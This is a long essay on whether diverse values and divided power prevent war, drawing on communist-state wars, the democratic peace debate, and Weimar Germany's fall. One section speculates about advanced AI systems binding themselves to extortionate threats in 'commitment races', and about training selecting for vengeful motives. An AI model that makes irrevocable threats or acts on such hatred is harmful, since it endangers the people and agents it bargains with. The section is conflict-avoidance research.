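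Different sacred values don't have to clash, since one people can worship a river and another a mountain. But people can also fight over a place because they revere it for the same reasons. Several Christian denominations share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, where Greek Orthodox and Armenian monks brawled in 2008 and Israeli police had to separate them. Long-standing rules set who may use and clean each part of the building, so even a very holy place can be divided in practice, although it helps that the monks have no armies.

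Sacred values can also protect people from extortion. If B considers paying tribute a sin and A knows this, A gains nothing by demanding it. But A may not know or believe this. If A then threatens B and B refuses to pay, A has to either back down or carry out the threat.

The essay on fanaticism claims more broadly that fanaticism makes four of the five main causes of war worse. The first is overconfidence. In 2014 the Islamic State, with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, went to war with a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces. The second is sacred values. The third is that leaders can start wars whose burdens fall on other people, and fanatics in power usually remove the voters and institutions that might stop them. The fourth is the commitment problem, because people tend to believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises.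 The exception is the fifth cause, private information, though the essay speculates that a fanatic's willingness to take risks might make that worse too.

The point about commitment fits the example of the hateful A, because B believes the threat but cannot trust the offer to hold back. The point about leaders and their people is also relevant to value diversity. Normally many of an autocrat's subjects want peace, because they are the ones who will die. According to the essay, a fanatical ideology can persuade them to share the leader's view, as when tens of thousands of volunteers from more than eighty countries joined the Islamic State. So agreement between rulers and ruled can make war more likely, although subjects who disagree can prevent a war only if they have some power over the decision.

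Some of the essay's examples for this claim have other explanations. It suggests that Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because the Finns could not trust a totalitarian state to stop after its first demands. But a tsar who wanted the same land would have caused the same worry. Fearon mentions Finland as a small country that may fight a losing war to show that it will be hard to subjugate, a motive that does not depend on its enemy's ideology. Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, less than two years after he signed a non-aggression pact with Stalin, is better evidence that a fanatic's promises are unreliable.

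None of the four causes requires the two sides to have different creeds, and communist states have gone to war with each other. The essay describes a way of holding values, with certainty, hatred and no willingness to compromise. *The puzzle of war*, an introduction to Fearon's model, lists "unreasonable" preferences as a cause of war separate from information and commitment problems. The most extreme hatred fits sensibly in that category. If A gains more from B's pain than B would give up to avoid it, better information and enforceable promises would not produce a deal.

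### Threats between AI systems

Clifton thinks that advanced AI could change bargaining because AI systems may be better than people at making binding commitments, modifying themselves and predicting what others will do. In the extortion game, A backs down after a refusal if it has made no binding commitment. A human ruler who has sworn to attack may also back down, but an engineer might be able to build an AI system that cannot back down.

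This could lead to a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to bind itself to a threat before the other does. Clifton compares it to the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and one can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, the swerver loses 1 and the other driver gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. In one equilibrium, both drivers choose at random and each drives straight on one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. The payoffs are the same for both drivers, so the crash doesn't result from a difference in values.

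Greater openness might help or hurt. A state that watches its neighbour closely may notice a doomsday device in time to object. But openness also makes threats more effective, because throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken only works if the other driver can see it. Clifton describes a more hopeful use of openness, proposed by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that reads the other player's program and cooperates only if the two are identical. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Self-interested players can cooperate this way without a common government, as long as they can be sure that the program controls what the other player does.

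Clifton suggests that each side commit to punishing only those who refuse a particular split of the prize, rather than anyone who doesn't surrender all of it. Both sides could do better this way than in a race. The simplest version fails if they have different ideas of a fair split or slightly different estimates of the payoffs, so Clifton suggests committing to a longer bargaining procedure instead.

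Another proposal, which Clifton credits to Baumann, is for the target of a threat to adopt a "surrogate goal", something it doesn't really value but will act as if it does. Suppose that B credibly treats the destruction of a pile of stones as a loss of 40, and that A would lose only 1 by destroying them. A will then threaten the stones instead of the province, so nobody suffers if B refuses, and the number of powers doesn't have to change. But A's smaller loss makes extortion a little more attractive, since A now profits if B refuses less than 10/11 of the time, up from 5/6. B will also still give in sometimes. The difficulty is convincing A that B will treat the stones like the province.

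Clifton thinks a single dominant actor is "prima facie preferable" for avoiding conflict, at least once its position is secure, but adds that the full analysis is probably not so simple. The extortion game gives one reason for caution, since a hateful actor would do harm even if it had no rivals. Some philosophers argue that several superintelligent systems would be safer than one because people would be less likely to lose all their power. The two views are compatible, since a world with several such systems could both leave people more influence and contain more threats.

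Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways advanced AI systems might bind themselves in a world with several powers, and discusses the practical problems with each. Many ordinary commitments depend on particular circumstances. For example, lending an expensive camera to a sibling is safer than lending to a stranger, because siblings will keep seeing each other. Leskelä is more interested in methods that work for many kinds of agreement and don't depend on one design of AI.

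Such general methods could solve the gunslingers' problem, but they could just as well help A commit to an attack. Human law is more selective. Clifton points out that courts enforce contracts, but the law typically doesn't let someone who makes a threat ask to be jailed for not carrying it out. Being selective requires a common authority, or at least common rules, for deciding which commitments to support.

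Later writers have been fairly hopeful about the technology. One reader replied to Leskelä that an AI system might not need to understand another system's inner workings to trust it. Testing how a neural network behaves might sometimes be enough, if its owner had committed in advance to using that network, for instance through a blockchain. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, a 2023 workshop paper, notes that existing commitment mechanisms have weaknesses, including poor privacy and mediators who may serve their own interests. It points to cryptographic devices already in use that can coordinate software agents with real money at stake. This is encouraging for trade, but it doesn't show that such devices could restrain a state or an AI system powerful enough to destroy them.

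*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* finds more reason to worry about the period before such systems exist. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. This resembles the example of the province. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI may prefer to fight while it still has a chance, because the rival cannot easily promise not to use its lead.

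Divided power could also affect what AI systems come to want. DiGiovanni suggests that they might acquire vengeful motives through selection pressures like those that produced such motives in people. In the extortion game, A's threat is believable without a commitment device if A enjoys B's pain. If developers trained AI systems to win such contests, they might select for something like hatred. A system trained this way would still be dangerous if it later defeated all its rivals.

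## Communist wars and the peace among democracies

In the extortion example, two rulers with the same creed could still threaten each other if each put their own country first. Something similar happened among communist states between 1969 and 1979, when the Soviet Union fought China, Vietnam fought Cambodia, and China fought Vietnam, although all four governments claimed to follow Marx and Lenin. Democracies, by contrast, have hardly ever gone to war with one another, although they too are independent states that share a political doctrine.

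### How China and the Soviet Union fell out

In February 1950, a few months after the communists won the Chinese civil war, China and the Soviet Union signed a thirty-year treaty of alliance. The Soviets lent China $300 million at 1 percent interest and sent thousands of military personnel. In 1957 they promised China a prototype atomic bomb.

*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) traces how the partnership broke down. In 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced the crimes of his predecessor, Stalin. This threatened Mao Zedong's authority in China, and Mao defended Stalin as 70 percent correct. He later accused the Soviets of "revisionism", meaning they had abandoned true Marxism. When Mao asked for help with building submarines in 1958, the Soviets proposed a jointly owned fleet, which he took as an attempt to control China's military. In 1959, while negotiating a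 nuclear test ban with the United States, the Soviets went back on the promise of a bomb, and the next summer they withdrew all their advisers.

A shared doctrine made some of these quarrels worse. Communists saw themselves as one international movement, and Mao came to believe he was better qualified to lead it than Khrushchev. Two countries with unrelated religions would have had no such position to compete for. By 1964 Mao was calling the Soviet Union a "Hitler-type Fascist dictatorship".

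### The ambush on the Ussuri

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops crossed the frozen Ussuri River to Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island that both China and the Soviet Union claimed. Border guards had often brawled on such islands and hit each other with clubs. This time the Chinese fired automatic weapons and killed 31 Soviet guards. The Soviets attacked with a much larger force on 15 March, and more clashes followed over the summer. The whole conflict killed 58 Soviets according to Soviet sources and 72 Chinese according to Chinese sources, though other estimates differ.

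Goldstein interviewed eleven Russian and seven Chinese specialists for *Return to Zhenbao Island* and found broad agreement that China had planned the ambush. China's motive is less clear. Gerson thinks Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded communist Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and then claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries that strayed from the correct path. This claim, known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, could apply to China only because China was communist, so the ideology the two countries shared may have given Mao another reason to fear the Soviet Union.

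Goldstein doubts that fear was the main motive. The Soviets had intervened in Eastern Europe before, with Mao's support in 1956, and China had about 47 divisions near the border against 22 Soviet ones. He thinks Mao mainly needed a foreign enemy to unite China after the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed class enemies, had thrown the country into chaos. Neither explanation depends on the two governments wanting different kinds of society.

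If Mao did mean the ambush as a warning, it failed. The Soviets saw it as aggression and began hinting at a nuclear strike. In August the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to an attack on China. China's leaders then agreed to talks, but started to worry that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they fled Beijing and put their few nuclear weapons on full alert. This is the problem of private information that Fearon describes, and sharing an ideology did not solve it.

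### How Vietnam ended the Khmer Rouge's killings

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communists, took power in April 1975 under Pol Pot. They emptied the cities, abolished money and forced people to work on collective farms. In less than four years, between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's about 8 million people died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease.

Vietnam's communists had helped build the Cambodian movement, but the Khmer Rouge suspected them of wanting to dominate Cambodia and hated the Vietnamese as a people. They killed almost all the ethnic Vietnamese who had stayed in the country, and in 1978 they massacred perhaps 100,000 or more people in eastern Cambodia, whom they accused of having Vietnamese minds.

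The Khmer Rouge also raided Vietnam. According to Country Studies' *The Fall of Democratic Kampuchea*, border fighting in September 1977 caused as many as 1,000 Vietnamese civilian casualties. Vietnam counterattacked with 20,000 troops in October, added 58,000 in December and withdrew in January. The raids continued, and in April 1978 the Khmer Rouge killed more than 3,000 civilians at Ba Chuc. Vietnam launched a full invasion on 25 December and captured Phnom Penh, the capital, two weeks later, ending the mass killing.

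Saving Cambodians was probably not Vietnam's main aim. The historian Bernd Schaefer, interviewed in Khmer Times' *Why Did Vietnam Overthrow the Khmer Rouge in 1978?*, says East German files show that Vietnam was committed to replacing Pol Pot from early 1978 because it considered a friendly government in Cambodia essential to its own security. China was arming the Khmer Rouge, and The Cambodia Daily's *China’s defence ties with Cambodia raise red flags for Vietnam* describes Vietnam's fear of being caught between China and Cambodia. *The Decision to Invade Cambodia December 1978* (2024) argues that the raids and the Khmer Rouge's hatred of Vietnam only partly explain the invasion, and that Vietnam's domestic situation also mattered.

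The timing supports the view that Vietnam acted in its own interest. It kept up a public show of friendship with the Khmer Rouge until the end of 1977, by which time they had been killing Cambodians for more than two years. Even so, a neighbour's army stopped them when nobody inside Cambodia could. This is better evidence for having several independent states than the Armenian case was, though the outcome also depended on luck. If the Khmer Rouge had not attacked a much stronger neighbour, Vietnam might well have left them alone.

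Other governments then sided with the regime Vietnam had overthrown. In September 1979 the UN General Assembly voted 71 to 35, with 34 abstentions, to let Pol Pot's government keep Cambodia's seat. Many countries objected to any invasion of a sovereign state. China and the United States, which both voted with the majority, also wanted to limit the influence of Vietnam's ally, the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *How The 1979 China-Vietnam War Forever Reshaped Asia* (2020) says that China, Thailand and the United States helped the Khmer Rouge and other groups fight the Vietnamese over the next decade, although American aid officially went only to the non-communist groups. Vietnam withdrew in 1989, after tens of thousands of its soldiers had been killed or wounded.

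Vietnam, a one-party communist state, ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killings in Cambodia, which were among the worst of the twentieth century. The United States, the world's leading democracy, then helped the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the UN.

### China's "lesson" for Vietnam

China attacked Vietnam on 17 February 1979 with more than 300,000 troops. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, had explained the policy to reporters in Washington a few weeks earlier. The China Project's *The ‘necessary lessons’ of the 1979 Sino-Vietnamese War* (2022) quotes him: "If you don’t teach them some necessary lessons, it just won’t do." His army captured three provincial capitals and left within a month. Chinese sources admit to 6,900 dead, while outside studies cited by The National Interest put the toll at around 26,000 Chinese and 30,000 to 35,000 Vietnamese soldiers.

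In *China's 1979 War with Vietnam*, Zhang discusses causes including border clashes, Vietnam's treatment of its ethnic Chinese, its alliance with the Soviet Union and its invasion of Cambodia. Many Chinese were also angry that Vietnam seemed ungrateful for the $20 billion in aid China had given it over two decades. Past solidarity had raised China's expectations, so Vietnam's independence looked like betrayal.

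Solidarity had some effect on the war itself. Zhang reports that Vietnam's leaders could not believe "a fraternal socialist country" would attack them, and their prime minister and army chief were away in Phnom Penh when China attacked. Many Chinese soldiers could not understand why they should fight an old ally. The army held lectures and "accusation meetings" to make them hate the Vietnamese.

Deng could overcome the soldiers' reluctance because they had no say in the decision and there was no free press to report their doubts. He consulted a few trusted colleagues first, then asked the party's leadership for formal approval. Zhang thinks it unlikely that anyone would have challenged him.

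### Did the communist states share values?

Someone who believes that shared values bring peace could reply that these governments shared only a doctrine of one-party rule and a state-owned economy. Each cared most about its own security, territory and standing, like the self-interested rulers in the extortion game. The Khmer Rouge's hatred of the Vietnamese, for example, had little to do with Marxism.

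This reply seems right, but it makes the belief much less useful for predicting peace. Outsiders can read a government's doctrine, but they can't easily tell how much its leaders would give up for another country's people. Vietnam's leaders had worked with the Chinese for decades and still misjudged them. So if someone predicts that several future powers will live in peace because they profess the same ideals, it is fair to ask how much each would sacrifice for the others.

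Three conflicts also don't show that communist states were unusually warlike. The publisher's description of *Why Vietnam Invaded Cambodia*, a book by Stephen Morris, calls the Cambodian conflict the only extended war between two communist regimes. In 1978 there were sixteen established communist states, which formed 24 pairs of neighbours with a land border. Three of those pairs fought each other between 1969 and 1979. (This leaves out newer Marxist governments, such as those in Africa. Including them would add the Ogaden War of 1977 and 1978, in which Somalia invaded Ethiopia.)

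Many of the pairs of communist states that stayed at peace were in Eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union dominated its allies. Hungary and Romania had a long-standing quarrel over Transylvania, but neither could have attacked the other without Soviet permission. That peace seems to have come more from Soviet control than from shared values. People were also killed when the Soviets sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep that control.

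### How rarely democracies fight each other

The political scientist Michael Doyle brought the idea of a "democratic peace" to wide attention in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983). He compared a list of liberal states with a list of wars since 1816 and found that stable liberal states had fought many wars but none against each other. There are a few borderline cases. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. About 1,000 soldiers died, which is roughly the number researchers usually require to call a conflict a war.

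Because wars are rare, many studies count "militarised disputes" instead, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Bruce Russett and John Oneal did this in *Triangulating Peace* (2001), using data from 1886 to 1992. They treated each pair of states in each year as one observation, and concentrated on pairs that were neighbours or included a major power. After adjusting for distance, relative strength, alliances, trade and membership of international organisations, they found that the risk of a dispute was about a third lower when the democracy score of the pair's less democratic member was one standard deviation higher. This is a much weaker result than "democracies never fight", but it covers minor disputes as well as wars, and the difference in democracy it measures is smaller than that between a dictatorship and a democracy.

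David Spiro objected in *The Insignificance of the Liberal Peace* (1994) that the absence of wars between democracies might be due to chance. Suppose that one pair of states in a thousand goes to war each year and there are 100 democratic pairs. The chance of no war between democracies in a given year is then about 90 percent, even if democracy makes no difference. Russett replied that we should look at many years together. With the same invented numbers, the chance of no such war in fifty years is below 1 percent. But Spiro pointed out that fifty peaceful years are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, because if France and Belgium are at peace this year, they will probably be at peace next year for the same reasons.

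A more serious criticism is that the Cold War explains the peace among democracies. In *Common Interests or Common Polities?* (1997), Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found that pairs of democracies had fewer disputes than other pairs only after 1945. They attributed this to the common interests that the Cold War created. Defenders of the democratic peace answered that there were few democracies before 1914, and that Russett and Oneal's result holds even after adjusting for alliances. Western Europe's democracies also did not start fighting each other when the Soviet Union collapsed. This counts against Farber and Gowa's explanation, although most of those countries were still in NATO.

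Erik Gartzke proposed in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that open markets and economic development explain the peace among democracies, since the effect of democracy disappeared when he controlled for them. Allan Dafoe re-examined this analysis in 2011 and attributed the result largely to technical choices, including ones that dropped observations from before 1966 and from some communist countries.

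More recently, Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) calculated that an overlooked cause would have to be 47 times as common among democratic pairs as among other pairs to explain away the whole association. The equivalent figure for smoking and lung cancer is about nine. The association is therefore very unlikely to be due to some unnoticed difference. But this doesn't show which feature of democracies keeps the peace, because elections, free newspapers and liberal values usually come together.

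### Rosato's objections

Sebastian Rosato argued in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003) that the usual explanations for peace among democracies fail even if the pattern is real.

One explanation is that democracies settle disputes peacefully at home and extend the same respect to each other. Rosato pointed out that the United States helped overthrow or undermine elected governments during the Cold War, including those of Iran, Guatemala and Chile. European democracies also fought many wars to acquire or keep colonies. Another explanation is that voters punish leaders for costly wars. Rosato found that autocrats who lost wars or fought costly ones were removed from office about as often as democratic leaders, and were more likely to be exiled, jailed or killed. He thought American power better explained the peace, which he saw mostly in Western Europe and the Americas after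 1945.

Branislav Slantchev, Anna Alexandrova and Gartzke replied in 2005 that the theory is about probabilities, so a list of exceptions cannot refute it. Doyle replied that elections, respect for rights and trade produce peace only in combination, whereas Rosato had tested the explanations one by one. Both points are reasonable, although Doyle's makes the theory harder to test. The covert operations are still hard to explain if shared values produce the peace. None of them became an open war between democracies, and American leaders may have kept them secret partly because voters would have objected. If so, voters, rather than shared values, restrained the leaders, and only from actions the voters could see.

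Crises in which democracies nearly fought are another way to test the influence of shared values. Christopher Layne (1994) studied four such crises, including the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France nearly went to war over control of the upper Nile. He found that France withdrew because it was militarily weaker, and he saw little sign that either side was influenced by the other being a democracy.

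Some evidence supports the other side. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked British and American adults about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and told a random half that it was a democracy. Support for attacking it was more than ten percentage points lower in that half. People saw a democracy as less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack one. These answers suggest that at least some citizens care about people who live under a system like their own, though answering a survey is different from deciding whether to go to war.

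### What the democracies had that the communists lacked

Alliances and a common enemy can't fully explain the peace among democracies, because communist states had both. The 1950 alliance treaty between China and the Soviet Union was still formally in force when they fought on the Ussuri, and each still regarded the United States as an enemy.

American dominance is a better candidate, since it resembled Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe. But the two powers treated disobedient allies very differently. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country, which they did. Two years later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, which had not even tried to leave the Soviet alliance.

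Internal checks probably explain part of this difference. An American president who wanted to invade France would have needed money from Congress and the support of a public that could read the French side of the argument. Mao and Deng needed the support of only a few colleagues. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that democratic leaders need broad support to stay in power, so they cannot easily use private rewards to keep their backers after a defeat. They therefore try hard to win the wars they fight and avoid wars they might lose. This makes democracies unattractive targets for each other, even if their leaders are entirely selfish.

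Open politics can also reduce the problems of information and trust that lead to war. Kenneth Schultz argues that an opposition party has a reason to expose a government's bluff, so a foreign government can take a threat more seriously when the opposition supports it. A government's promises may be more believable when a parliament has approved them and courts can enforce them, although a new government may still abandon a treaty.

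None of this requires citizens to have the same ultimate aims. It even depends on their freedom to disagree, since an opposition party that always agreed with the government would expose nothing. Much of what democracies share is a set of rules for living with different values, and those rules also make it harder for one leader to start a war.

These checks offer much less protection to people outside the group. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect democracies to be quite willing to attack opponents who are too weak to resist, which fits the colonial wars on Rosato's list. Shared values did not protect Cambodians either. The democracies did not send an army to stop the Khmer Rouge, and many condemned Vietnam when it did.

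## Germany from 1928 to 1945

In 1928 Germany was a democracy with free elections, independent courts, self-governing federal states and a party for almost every outlook. By August 1934 Adolf Hitler had taken control of or abolished all of these, and it took foreign armies to remove him. Germany's diversity of values and its strong foreign rivals did not prevent the Holocaust, though the rivals eventually ended it.

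### How Germans voted

The Weimar Republic took its name from the town where an elected assembly wrote its constitution in 1919. Social Democrats and Communists competed for workers' votes, the Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party represented Catholics, and liberals, conservatives and farmers had parties of their own. In the election of May 1928, the Nazis won 12 of the 491 seats in parliament, the Reichstag, and five other parties with a total of 301 seats then formed a government.

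Then the Depression began. The vote shares below are from *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*, a data sheet from the Bundestag, Germany's present parliament.

| Percent of the vote | May 1928 | Sept 1930 | July 1932 | Nov 1932 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nazis** | 2.6 | 18.3 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 43.9 |
| **Communists** | 10.6 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| **Nazis and Communists together** | 13.2 | 31.4 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
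| **Social Democrats** | 29.8 | 24.5 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| **Catholic parties** | 15.2 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| **Everyone else** | 41.8 | 29.4 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

The combined Nazi and Communist vote rose from 13 to 56 percent, and the Nazis account for 41 of those 43 points. Althaus and co-authors, in their essay on fanaticism, cite the combined rise as a sign that two extremes were strengthening each other. But the Communists gained about six points by November 1932 and lost most of that gain in March 1933, when the police were already arresting Communists. The Bundestag's *Wahlen in der Weimarer Republik* calls the March 1933 election only partly democratic, so the combined 50 percent of November 1932 is a better measure of what Germans freely chose.

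Between 1928 and July 1932, the Catholic parties kept their voters, but the liberal, conservative and small parties lost three quarters of theirs. Gary King and colleagues (2008) found in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* that unemployed people turned mainly to the Communists, while shopkeepers, small farmers and others who were poor but at little risk of losing a job turned to the Nazis.

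### Polarisation without more diversity

Polarisation is a form of value diversity in which people gather in a few hostile camps. It can grow while diversity shrinks. If a country goes from ten equally sized parties to two, the chance that two random voters support different parties falls from 90 to 50 percent, but the country may be much closer to civil war. In *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005), José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol found that countries whose ethnic make-up was close to two equal groups had more civil wars, whereas ethnic diversity itself predicted little.

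Weimar Germany seems to have changed in a similar way. The chance that two random voters had chosen different parties fell from about 84 percent in 1928 to 77 percent in July 1932. Votes are a crude guide to values, but these show no increase in diversity. However, half of voters now supported one of two parties that hated each other and wanted to abolish the republic.

After the July 1932 election, the Nazis and Communists held 319 of the 608 seats in the Reichstag, enough to bring down any government, but they would never have formed one together. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori used Weimar as an example of what he called "polarised pluralism", a system with several parties and enemies of the constitution at both ends of the political spectrum.

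### Did the extremes radicalise each other?

Nazis and Communists did each use the other's violence to justify their own apocalyptic story, as the essay on fanaticism claims. On 17 July 1932 Nazi stormtroopers marched through a left-wing part of Altona, near Hamburg, and 18 people died in the shooting that followed, most of them from police bullets. Fear of communism also brought the Nazis middle-class votes and conservative allies.

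But historians of the street fighting don't describe the two sides as equal partners. In *Beating the Fascists?* (1983), Eve Rosenhaft shows young Communists in Berlin fighting largely to keep stormtroopers out of their neighbourhoods. Dirk Schumann, who studied the Prussian province of Saxony, stresses that nationalist leagues made violence part of everyday politics and that much of the middle class was willing to accept it when it was aimed at the left. In 1986 Ernst Nolte went much further than the essay and presented Nazi crimes as a reaction to Soviet ones. Most historians rejected this, partly because violent nationalism and antisemitism had flourished in Germany before the Russian Revolution.

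Divisions among the Nazis' opponents may have mattered as much. In November 1932 the Social Democrats and Communists together won 221 seats to the Nazis' 196. But the Communists, following Moscow, called the Social Democrats "social fascists", and in 1931 they had joined the Nazis in a failed campaign to dissolve Prussia's parliament. The Social Democrats had used right-wing paramilitaries against a Communist uprising in 1919. Both parties claimed to be Marx's heirs, so this is another case in which a shared doctrine did little to help people cooperate.

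### Government by decree

The five-party government fell in March 1930 after its members quarreled over who should pay for unemployment insurance. The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning of the Centre Party, had no majority for his budget, so he turned to Article 48 of the constitution, which allowed the president to issue emergency decrees. The Reichstag could repeal a decree by majority vote, but the president could then dissolve the Reichstag.

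In July 1930 Brüning used both powers, and the resulting election gave the Nazis 107 seats. According to *Caricature of Heinrich Brüning (July 11, 1930)*, in the German Historical Institute Washington's collection German History in Documents and Images, the framers had meant Article 48 for the rarest emergencies, but Germany was now in essence under a presidential dictatorship. The Reichstag could still repeal decrees but was afraid to. In December the Social Democrats voted against repealing Brüning's new decrees because, according to the chronology *December 1930*, repeal could have meant another dissolution. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while President Paul von Hindenburg issued about sixty decrees.

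Clashing values and interests made a majority hard to find, but it was the Weimar constitution that gave power to one man, the president, whenever parliament could not agree. West Germany's constitution of 1949 lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing another. Under that rule, the Nazis and Communists could still have blocked laws, but they could not have removed a government without agreeing on its successor.

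Prussia, the largest federal state, lost its independence before Hitler took office. It had about three fifths of Germany's people, a Social Democratic premier and its own large police force. On 20 July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen, a conservative, used the shootings in Altona as a pretext to depose its government by decree. The Social Democrats went to court instead of calling on their supporters to resist. The court ruled partly in their favour in October, but Papen kept control of the police.

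Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, although the Nazis had lost two million votes in the November election. Papen had persuaded Hindenburg that a cabinet with only three Nazis could keep Hitler under control. The decision was made by a tiny circle of landowners, officers and politicians who mostly disliked parliamentary government. So too few people held power at this step, and their views were too similar.

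### How the remaining checks fell

On 27 February 1933 a Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, set fire to the Reichstag building. The government falsely blamed a Communist plot, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Decree* explains that the decree let the police hold opponents without a specific charge and let the central government overthrow state governments. Within two weeks the central government had put its own commissioners in charge of the states the Nazis did not yet run, including Catholic Bavaria, whose leaders had different values from Hitler's but no army.

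Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9 percent on 5 March and needed their conservative partners for a majority. On 23 March the government asked the Reichstag for the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* records Hitler's false assurance that he would use this power only in emergencies. The historian Stibbe describes how the centrist parties had already passed two enabling acts in late 1923 to protect the republic, because they preferred a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms to giving the army full powers.

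The Enabling Act needed two thirds of the votes. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Nazis kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from their seats, and stationed stormtroopers and SS men in the chamber. A research paper by the Bundestag (2014) gives the result as 444 to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. The 444 votes would still have been enough if every missing Communist and Social Democrat had voted no. But if the two Catholic parties had voted no, the Act would have fallen a few votes short even with those members absent.

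Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, uses records of the Centre deputies' internal discussions to explain why the Catholic parties agreed to the Enabling Act. The Centre's 72 deputies were impressed by Hitler's promises, which included respect for the Catholic Church, but they were also frightened. *Das Ergebnis der Abstimmung*, a German teaching sheet, describes how Eugen Bolz refused his consent in a trial vote among the Centre's deputies and then gave way to the majority. The regime executed him in January 1945.

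The Centre's deputies did not share Hitler's values and still had some power that day, but they gave it up in return for a promise of toleration, much as the Armenians had depended on the sultan's word. Otto Wels, who led the Social Democrats, told Hitler that the Act could not destroy "ideas that are eternal and indestructible" (Wels (1933), in *Speech by the Social Democrat Otto Wels*). His party returned after the war, but until then its ideas could not protect anyone.

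Judges were among the few people who could still have objected to the Act, but they accepted it as legitimate. The courts had long favored the right. In 1922 the statistician Emil Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the right since 1919, 326 of them unpunished, and 22 by the left, most of them severely punished. The judges were independent, but most had begun their careers under the emperor and had little love for the republic, so the lack of value diversity among powerholders did real damage. Their independence still mattered in December 1933, when the supreme court acquitted the four Communists on trial with van der Lubbe. Hitler responded by creating a new court for treason cases.

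The government banned the Social Democrats in June 1933, the other parties dissolved themselves, and a law of 14 July made the Nazi party the only legal one. In early 1934 the government abolished the state parliaments and then the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states, although the Enabling Act protected it. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the presidency and the armed forces swore a personal oath to him. They could still have removed him, but many officers welcomed his plans to rearm, and in June he had ordered the murder of the leaders of the stormtroopers, the army's main rivals.

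At that point Germans still held many different values, at least in private. Catholics went to Mass and former Social Democrats met in one another's kitchens, but no institution that disagreed with Hitler commanded any armed force.

### Popper's paradox of tolerance

Karl Popper, a philosopher from a Viennese family of Jewish descent, wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand, where he had moved before Germany annexed Austria. In a footnote, he argues that if a society tolerates even the intolerant without limit, they will destroy the tolerant people, and tolerance with them. He calls this the "paradox of tolerance".

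Popper thought it unwise to suppress intolerant ideas as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, if their followers refused to listen to arguments and answered with "fists or pistols". This rule is narrower than the ban on hateful opinions that people sometimes cite him to support.

The Nazis met that condition by 1923, when Hitler attempted an armed coup in Munich. The republic had the legal powers Popper recommends. It passed a law against its violent enemies in 1922, and Brüning's government banned the stormtroopers in April 1932. But it left these powers with people who didn't want to use them against the right. The Munich court gave Hitler a mild sentence, and he was free again by the end of 1924. Papen lifted the ban on the stormtroopers after two months.

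The rule itself is also dangerous, because whoever decides who is too intolerant to tolerate can use that power against all opponents, and a fanatic will be the first to do so. The stated purpose of the decree of February 1933 was defence against Communist violence, which is very close to the reason Popper gives for suppression, and the Communists really were hostile to the republic.

In 1949, West Germany gave only its constitutional court the power to ban a party, to keep the decision away from the government. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communists in 1956. This arrangement seems a sensible way to apply Popper, though it again depends on having judges who are independent and willing to defend democracy.

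### The neighbours give way

Germany was surrounded by states that could have stopped Hitler early, and Fascist Italy was the first to try. When Austrian Nazis murdered their country's chancellor in July 1934, Benito Mussolini moved Italian troops to the Austrian border, and Hitler disowned the plot. Mussolini wanted a weak neighbour, whatever its ideology. After Britain and France opposed his invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, he moved closer to Germany, and in 1938 he let Hitler annex Austria.

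Britain and France were slow to resist Hitler. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had agreed to keep demilitarised. France had the stronger army but did not use it. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France accepted his demand for the German-speaking border regions of Czechoslovakia. Their leaders dreaded another world war, needed time to rearm and hoped that he only wanted to unite German speakers, a hope he had good reason to encourage. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, and Britain promised to defend Poland.

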